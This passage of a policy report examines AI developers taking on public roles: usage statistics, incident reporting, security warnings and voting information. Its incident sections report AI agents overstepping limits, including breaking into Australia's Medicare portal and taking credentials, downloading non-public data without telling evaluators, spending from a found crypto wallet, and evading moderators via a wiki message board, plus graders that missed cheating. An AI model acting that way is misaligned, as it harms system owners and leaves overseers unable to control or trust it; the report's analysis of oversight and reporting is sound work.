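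According to Anthropic, Claude then classifies each conversation by answering a standard set of questions, including whether it was for work, study or personal use, how complex the task was, how much Claude decided for itself and whether it succeeded. Claude also matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. The tax return might count as accounting work even if the user is a baker doing the shop's books. Anthropic concedes that it cannot be sure what jobs its users have.

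To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers work with grouped results rather than the text of individual conversations. The company then publishes a report and tables of the grouped data. The June tables are monthly and separate use of Claude's chat and office products from traffic that software developers send through its API.

In the June edition, Claude produced an identifiable output in 93% of chat and office conversations. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. People delegated much more in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, where a typical blog post took one human prompt, compared with 13 exchanges in the chat and office products.

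Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs. Users who delegated the most work to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. Anthropic could not rule out the simplest explanation, that people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more to it.

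The index's best-known figure is the share of occupations in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. By the March edition it was about 49%, up from 36% in the first edition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* and Goldschlag. The figure is easy to misread because it counts kinds of task, not hours. If a few lawyers use Claude to summarise cases, that task counts, even if most lawyers still do it themselves.

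### What Google counted and left out

In 2025 OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT use, and Goldschlag reports that writing was the most common task. In June 2026 Google promised to share "detailed insights on how people use our AI tools at work and home". A month later it published ATLAS, an analysis of 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues report in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (2026) that automated filters removed personal details and Google's Gemini models summarised the conversations. Software then grouped similar summaries, discarded any group with fewer than ten users and matched the rest to official lists of occupations and daily activities.

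Google found AI use in occupations that cover just over 88% of American employment, but in the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for only 21% of tasks. Work accounted for 14% of conversations in Google's app and AI search, compared with 45% on Claude in February. Neither percentage describes AI use in general, and differences between the products probably explain part of the gap, since people also use search engines for personal matters such as planning holidays.

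Anthropic and Google also define automation differently. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude an instruction and little further input, or goes back and forth to adjust the result, as in "edit this email…make it more casual". Google looked for attempts to automate a task from start to finish, and found them in less than 10% of conversations about non-routine mental work.

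Google's omissions matter more than its definitions. ATLAS leaves out Google Workspace, Gemini Enterprise and the content of paid API traffic. Google keeps no logs for its business tools, according to Axios' *Google* (2026). A company replacing its customer service staff with AI would probably use one of these products, not the free app. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that business use may be under-represented, but still write that ATLAS offers no evidence that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. That is true of the data they have, but the data would miss much of any such displacement. Google also sells AI to employers, so it has an obvious interest in the reassuring interpretation.

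### From Claude's users to the whole workforce

Anthropic says that its survey does not represent the general population. About 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% of the linked sample were women. The company also excluded people who had used Claude in fewer than five sessions.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people in computer and mathematical jobs think AI could do most of their work, and 20% of people in other jobs think the same of theirs. With 30% of its respondents in computer and mathematical jobs, the survey would report 32% (0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 20). In the actual workforce, where about 4% of people hold those jobs, the figure would be about 22% (0.04 × 60 + 0.96 × 20). Researchers can correct for this themselves with official employment figures.

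Adjusting Claude's own data can't correct for people who never answered because they don't use AI. Suppose 40% of workers use it, close to the share in Allen's note, and the 22% is right for them. If only 5% of the other workers would agree, the figure for the whole workforce falls to about 12% (0.40 × 21.6 + 0.60 × 5), and the original survey result would be almost three times too high. The missing answers would have to come from another source, such as a government survey of all workers.

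### A study of young workers

Independent economists already rely on developers' data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to study employment in jobs that AI might affect. Goldschlag reports the paper's main finding, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for firm-wide shocks.

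The payroll records did not show how people used AI in each occupation, so the study used the Anthropic Economic Index for that. It found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, not those where Claude mostly assisted them. This part of the finding depends on Claude having sorted the conversations correctly, and on a definition of automation that includes polishing an email.

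Other researchers can download Anthropic's tables, reweight them or combine them with different employment data, but they cannot draw a new sample, read the conversations or check Claude's classifications against their own. Google allows less access, limiting the final ATLAS dataset to a small internal team. Repeating the Stanford study in full would also require ADP's private records.

Researchers have instead tested the broader result with other data, and their findings cast doubt on it. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two of the Google economists behind ATLAS, used job advertisements and found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their conclusion suits their employer, but it is harder to dismiss because a separate team found the same with career profiles and unemployment insurance claims. Another study found that working from home predicted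 the fall in early-career hiring better than AI did.

### Developers' figures about their own progress

Usage data at least describes millions of customers, some of whom also answer government surveys, but figures on how fast AI is improving often come from inside a single company. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

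In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale. Claude leads if it does most of a job under supervision, such as finding out why a training run has slowed down. It collaborates if a researcher closely directs it through large parts of the job. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

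Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. An AI agent usually leaves a detailed log, while a researcher may never write down an important idea, so the records could overstate Claude's part. Claude might also overrate its own contribution. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks any frontier developer could produce the same index with its own data and have a third party validate it. That would make the index far more useful if the companies divided up their work in similar ways.

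In the same release, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week in July went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called this figure conservative because, when work helped safety and capabilities equally, it counted that work as capability work. One week is weak evidence for the whole year. Anthropic plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor these measures, though its redactions to METR's November assessment suggest that the public may not see all the evidence.

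Even an accurate figure for staff productivity could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how one thinks research turns effort into progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require staff productivity gains about ten times larger than those it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a roughly 40-fold speed-up in their work, but guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

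In November OpenAI published a different measure, its models' pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to reason and follow instructions. A lower loss is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use the measure to set common limits. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that scores are hard to compare across companies because they train on different data and split text into different units.

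Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" proposal on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. A limit based on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on a general index of capabilities (137 against 149), according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

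Kaplan also disclosed that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislators chose that number as SB 53's threshold without knowing how much capability a developer could get below it. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) considered the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

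Outsiders can't confirm the correction. A low figure makes Anthropic look efficient, which may appeal to investors. But the disclosure also helps competitors, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. These points make the disclosure more credible, though a regulator with access to training records wouldn't have to weigh the company's motives.

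### How company figures compare with official statistics

Official statisticians are supposed to publish their methods, release results under fixed rules and work independently of anyone with a stake in the numbers. The table compares the Census Bureau's business survey and three company releases against these requirements.

| | Census business survey | Anthropic Economic Index | Google's ATLAS | Anthropic's research measures |
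|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | A sample of all American employers | Claude users | Users of three Google products | Anthropic |
| **Methods** | Questions, sampling and margins of error published | Classifications and changes published | Processing steps and accuracy tests published | Scale and general method published |
| **Data for outsiders** | Public tables | Public grouped tables | Published findings; dataset restricted | Published figures; evaluators to get access |
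| **Timing** | Every two weeks | Anthropic decides | Google decides | Anthropic promises regular updates |
| **Independence** | Government agency with no AI to sell | Developer | Developer, with review by two outside economists | Developer, whose models rate the work |

The companies do best on methods. Google tested its classifications against human judgements and against artificial conversations with known answers, and Anthropic lists what it changed between editions. The Census Bureau goes further in some respects, since Bonney and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals and a review board checked that the published data would not expose any firm's confidential answers.

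The lack of release rules for developers is a bigger weakness. The White House budget office requires agencies to announce the release dates of major indicators, such as the monthly jobs report, in advance, so an administration can't quietly hold back bad news until after an election. A developer, however, can publish only when the numbers are flattering, or stop altogether. Goldschlag warns that a firm may decide at any point that producing public statistics is no longer worthwhile.

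No company measuring its own product can be fully independent, but the independence of official statistics is also under strain. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in 2025 and accused her of rigging jobs data without offering evidence. Sonderling, who arranged the data deals, shares the administration's doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses. The Census survey also has a low response rate, about 10 to 15% of the businesses it contacts. Still, McEntarfer's dismissal was public and economists could protest it, whereas a developer could drop an awkward figure before publication without anyone outside the company knowing.

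### Compulsory reporting

The Labor Department's agreements are on the second step of the five-step scale, because the companies supply material for work that the government still does. Sonderling has promised to publish the findings. Goldschlag wants more such agreements and suggests that a statistical agency could use them to match its confidential employment records to a developer's list of business customers, then compare hiring and departures at firms that buy AI with those at firms that don't. This would provide the comparison group that the Anthropic Economic Index lacks.

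A company can end a voluntary agreement whenever it wants. Congress could require every large developer to supply the same customer data in the same format, but the best-known proposal for compulsory reporting, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, puts the duty on employers. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill in November 2025, and it would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. A bipartisan group of senators has also urged the statistical agencies to count the hires, job postings and layoffs that result from AI. Google supports several bills on measuring AI's effects, including the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, according to PPC Land.

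Employers know things that developers don't, such as whom they dismissed and why. But a manager may blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales, because that sounds better to investors, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of a public backlash. The reason for a job cut also gets harder to identify over time. A firm that adopted AI three years ago and has since reorganised twice may not know which change led to the cut. Goldschlag would therefore use employers' own explanations mainly in the early years and rely more on comparisons between firms later.

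Customer records from developers would avoid that problem, but they may miss firms that download an open model and run it on their own computers. An agency would still have to ask those firms.

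## Developers as the source of incident reports, security warnings and voting information

The owner of a hacked computer needs to know straight away. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government found out only when OpenAI told it 83 days later.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote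 a small test file to the server.

| Australian date, 2026 | Days since breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| **12 August** | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| **10 September** | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| **11 September** | 84 | Agency staff notice the email |
| **15 September** | 88 | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
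| **19 September** | 92 | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| **24 September** | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| **29 September** | 102 | OpenAI apologises |
| **10 November** | 144 | The government publishes the recommendations of its Rapid Review |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay before notification at 84 days because it uses the American date of the breach.

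OpenAI did not notice the breach until more than half of the 97 days before the public announcement had passed, and found it only by reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It then took another 29 days to email the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

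The Australian government was slow too, taking almost 36 hours to read OpenAI's email, which had gone to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. The government's own systems had also failed to detect the break-in, and Albanese wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The email also turned out to be wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of this, but its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), gave a different account. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that the agent had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI may have discovered this after it sent the email, but an engineer who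 believed the first version would have had less reason to change the portal's passwords.

Outsiders still disagree about how much of a hack the Australian health portal incident was. Security specialists quoted in SC Media's *Was the Australia health portal incident a misconfiguration error?* pointed to archived code suggesting that the portal itself directed visitors to an entry point that needed no password. Albanese, however, had described an agent that kept working around blocks. The agent's activity logs could settle the question, but as of late September neither OpenAI nor the government had released them.

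The government's Rapid Review has not settled it either. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The public has only ministers' descriptions of the findings. Marles said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", which is hard to reconcile with the undetected break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that a joint ministerial statement called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

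The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents. It also called for clearer rules on when government agencies must pass on their own incidents. Much of the timeline above became public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in November.

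### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI began publishing incidents more systematically on 16 September, six days after it emailed Services Australia. It had previously treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in documents such as system cards, according to a company statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a new process and came with six reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it, but that technical staff decide whether to publish. Each report covers what happened, any harm and how the company found out.

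By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI typically discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest entries described events in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

OpenAI rated two of those four incidents as critical. In one, a model bypassed the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In the other, a model searching for public information entered an organisation's internal systems, changed them and kept its access even after undoing the changes. It downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables and did not report this to the evaluators, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In a third incident, a model found someone's cryptocurrency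 wallet and made a payment from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

These reports contain evidence that only the developer could have supplied. The report on the hospital case, for example, includes the model's written doubts about whether its actions were ethical. It also shows that an automated grader, another AI model, did not consistently flag the misconduct and marked some of the answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, argues that a grader that misses cheating may reward it and make it more likely next time. Details of the grading help researchers examine that hypothesis much more than a one-line admission that a model broke the rules would.

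But a list that the company compiles will leave out whatever it has missed or decided not to publish. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, until Hugging Face told it. Outside researchers exposed another case, in which OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down without telling the public.

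The total number of incidents is unclear. When California sued OpenAI in November, state attorney general Rob Bonta said the company had admitted to more than 80 incidents of "loss of control" and had not supplied all the details the state requested, according to the Bulgarian news report *Калифорния съди OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it had made serious and transparent efforts to understand the problem. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. These figures could all be accurate if they are based on different definitions of an incident, but outsiders cannot check which events each one includes.

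Comparing companies by their published incidents would be even more misleading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply have published more, so the difference doesn't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Voluntary reporting gives companies a reason to withhold incidents, because a company that publishes every fault can look worse than a rival that publishes none.

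### What developers must report

Mandatory reporting should remove that advantage, but the existing rules on AI incidents cover only some of the events on OpenAI's list. The table compares these rules with the American rules for aircraft. New York's reporting duties do not start until January 2027, so they did not apply to any of the events above.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | US aviation |
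|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Death or injury from a model out of control or from stolen model files; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely as in California | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | Accidents, and certain serious incidents even if nobody is hurt |
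| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Immediately |
| **Recipient** | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |
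| **Publication** | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Annual report by the new office | No duty to publish individual reports | Investigation reports and supporting evidence |

California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because nobody died or was hurt. The clause on deception applies only if the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a breach of health statistics is unlikely to meet that test.

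The EU Code comes closer because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. A five-day deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 17 August, 24 days before it sent its email. However, the report would have gone to EU regulators, and none of the AI rules in the table requires a developer to tell the owner of a computer its model broke into.

A reporting deadline also does not cover the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because it runs only from when the developer learns of an incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time than one that monitors them well. Legislators could address this by requiring developers to monitor their agents while they run. OpenAI wrote in a published incident report, which Forlini quotes, that it had since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic and blocked models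 from the live internet during training and evaluation.

### Who investigates

In American aviation, the NTSB controls the investigation of an accident, not the company involved. An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and recordings. It must also report a failure of the flight controls, even if the plane lands safely. The NTSB is independent of both the industry and its regulator, the FAA, so it can criticise either. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot impose fines or ground a fleet, and the regulator may reject its recommendations.

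The manufacturer still takes part, because its engineers know the aircraft best. It joins the investigation as a "party", supplies experts and data, and must not publish details without permission. Boeing broke this rule in June 2024, when it gave reporters unpublished information about the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX that January. The NTSB stopped sharing the information its investigators produced with Boeing, but Boeing still had to answer their questions.

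OpenAI had much more control over the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. According to Fortune (2026), it brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research and set the terms itself. The review covered roughly the week around the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which an independent investigator could have chosen to examine. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was published in August and included useful detail. For example, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board came from the hardest 22%. Fortune took this as a sign of how motivated the agents were to solve them.

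Aviation also learns from near misses through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names before publishing reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The Australian review proposes that the government explore similar protections for AI developers, building on existing limits on how officials may use information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the prime minister's announcement did not mention such protections. The announcement also left open what counts as an incident and how "rapidly" a company must report one. Protections for reporting should not let a company escape responsibility for serious harm, but without them it may not report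 a failure that hurt nobody.

An AI investigator could not copy every part of this system. A crash leaves wreckage, but the main evidence about a rogue agent may be logs on the developer's servers. The investigator would need a legal right to access those logs and rules against deleting them. It would also have to choose a small number of the tens of thousands of possible cases to investigate fully.

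### Warnings about misuse

Developers also warn the public about people who misuse their models. OpenAI has published reports on malicious use since February 2024, including one described by Gizmodo that covers scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns linked to governments. These reports are valuable because a developer can see an attacker's requests to its model, while police and cyber agencies usually see only the resulting attack.

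In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But security researchers complained that its public report lacked technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses, that other organisations could have used to check their own systems for similar attacks.

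Public cyber agencies exist to provide that kind of help to everyone. They collect reports from many companies, issue free warnings and coordinate the response to large attacks. Some can also give orders. The US cyber agency, CISA, can require civilian federal agencies to fix a dangerous flaw by a set date, which no AI developer can do.

Government cyber agencies assess the general threat themselves, but they may have to repeat a developer's account of a particular AI incident. The cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned in June 2026 that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, according to ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). They told leaders that their assumptions about risk could go out of date in months. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*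 (2026), an official Thai alert about the Hugging Face breach, relays OpenAI's disclosure that the agents had affected more organisations than the company first reported.

### Anthropic's choice of who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic took on a larger role in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers could have used the same ability to break into computers before anyone fixed the flaws.

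Anthropic therefore gave the model first to organisations that could use it for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

Someone who finds a flaw in software tells its maintainer privately, the maintainer writes and tests a repair, and users install it. Somebody then has to warn people who haven't installed it. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who could receive more reports than they can handle. Anthropic's choices affected which software was checked first and which maintainers had the model's help with repairs.

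The restriction was sensible, since an immediate public release would also have helped attackers. The partners' products run on billions of devices, so many people outside the programme would benefit from the repairs. But a hospital with its own specialised software, or a government outside the United States, had no right to access and no public body to appeal to. This comes close to the fourth step on the five-step scale, because organisations that needed the model had to accept Anthropic's decision. The executive order of June 2026 lets developers offer the government an early look at such models but does not require them to.

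Governments worked with Anthropic after the announcement. By late April, Australia was working with software providers, including Anthropic, to address possible weaknesses, according to Devdiscourse's *Australia Joins Forces with Anthropic to Tackle Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Anthropic could supply information about the model and the flaws it found, while the government had to identify which public systems were at risk and get them repaired.

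Australia's Department of Home Affairs also gave government agencies advice that a company selling AI might be reluctant to give. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department told them they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should first follow the Australian Signals Directorate's existing guidance on basic security. The advice was reasonable for most agencies, though the new tools were still relevant. In October, Australia took down several government websites for urgent repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

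### Chatbots and voting information

People may also act immediately on voting information from chatbots. A voter can ask a chatbot when to register, where to vote or what identification to bring. If the answer is wrong, the voter may not find out until it is too late.

In a survey before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). The figure does not measure how many voters relied on a chatbot for practical instructions, because it includes people who only planned to use AI and the question was not about polling places or deadlines.

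In a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics, and 14% of their answers in October were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. A voter's risk of getting a wrong or outdated answer therefore depended heavily on the chatbot, and the 14% average doesn't account for how many people use each one.

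Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface rather than the public website. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Even if Anthropic is right, the developer interface matters because other companies build products with it, and voters could get Claude's answers through those products. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

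An earlier test led to the same dispute over interfaces. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and academics, asked election officials and other experts to rate five models' answers to voters' questions. They judged about half of the answers inaccurate. That test also used developer interfaces, and Meta objected that the public would not normally use its model that way. The October 2026 error rate is much lower, but the two tests used different questions and scoring, so the difference is not a reliable measure of improvement.

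An election office has legal duties that a developer does not. Federal law requires American election officials to post a sample ballot, the voting hours and instructions at each polling place. Areas with enough voters who speak limited English must provide election materials in certain other languages. States that receive federal election funds must have a procedure for complaints about violations of federal voting requirements. If an office's mistake stops people from voting, a judge can sometimes order the polls to stay open longer. A developer doesn't have to answer questions about voting or keep its chatbot running on election day.

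Election offices' mistakes are easier to spot than a chatbot's. If a county prints the wrong date on its website, a journalist or a political party can see it and demand a correction. A chatbot answers in a private conversation and may give the next person a different answer. The county's election office may never learn that a chatbot gave voters the wrong date, and it has no list of those voters to contact.

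Even when officials notice an error, they may have to ask the company to fix it. After President Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, xAI's chatbot Grok falsely told users that the deadline for adding new candidates to the ballot had passed in nine states. Five secretaries of state, who oversee elections, wrote to Elon Musk on 5 August to complain that the chatbot had repeated the error for more than a week. Grok later began directing people with election questions to Vote.gov, a government website.

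## Why these functions move to developers

Expertise cannot be the only reason that developers take over public functions. In 2024, Grok gave voters the wrong ballot deadline, although the secretaries of state who wrote to Elon Musk knew their own deadlines better than anyone at xAI did. Four other common explanations are that developers hold information nobody else can get, that governments fail to do the work, that governments ask companies to do it, and that companies profit from it.

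These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If developers do the work because they have the experts, a government that hires enough specialists should be able to take it back. If they do it because they control the information, hiring will not help much without a legal right to see the records. If government inaction is the cause, a developer's role should shrink once a public body starts work. If governments invite developers to do the work, the government's request should come before the developers start. If developers are seeking commercial gain, they should choose functions that help them sell products or avoid regulation, and neglect the rest.

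### The gap in money, pay and computing power

CAISI, the main US testing body, has received $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a US think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

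UK AISI has much more money. Its parent ministry planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from then until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government added £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on CAISI to match Britain's spending on AI testing as a share of the total government budget.

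Each body's budget limits how many people it can hire. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff. IFP estimates that a federal technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so CAISI's $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for computing. The European Commission said in 2025 that the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and administrators, and many work on subjects other than frontier models.

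Federal pay makes hiring even harder. IFP's model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and IFP thinks senior researchers would need more. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, almost three times IFP's estimate of the full cost of employing one in the federal government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

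Computing power is a smaller obstacle to testing a frontier model than to training one. Developers spend billions of dollars on training, but an evaluator only has to run the finished model. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, therefore considers scarce experts a tighter limit on CAISI than computing. IFP's method implies that computing would take up about $6 million of an $84 million budget. Anthropic promised the organisations in Project Glasswing up to $100 million of free model use, ten times CAISI's annual appropriation. Supplying that use would cost Anthropic less than customers would pay for it.

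A public body could not train a frontier model on any of these budgets, but it could test one. The cost of testing is small for the US government. IFP points out that $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

### Experts who change sides

Expertise best explains developers' role in testing. Few people outside these companies have trained a frontier model, and people without that experience may miss ways to draw out a model's full ability. Expertise explains much less of developers' role in employment statistics, since the Census Bureau's statisticians know more about sampling than most AI engineers do.

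Britain has also shown that a government can acquire the expertise. UK AISI was set up in 2023, and three years later it could investigate Mythos 5's attack on a real software project and reach its own conclusions. It built this expertise partly by hiring from developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

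The US government almost did the same. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then dropped Burns within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, was chosen to lead CAISI instead but resigned in July, and Axios reported that the director of NIST would run it in the meantime.

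People also leave government for the industry. Cédric O, a former French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. These individual cases don't show how many people move in each direction.

Khan thinks a credible evaluator can hardly avoid hiring from frontier developers. She would manage the conflicts of interest with waiting periods and rules that bar new officials from decisions about their former employers. Under such rules, Burns could have led most of CAISI's work but not taken part in decisions about Anthropic or OpenAI, which would have included many of CAISI's most important ones.

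### Information that money cannot buy

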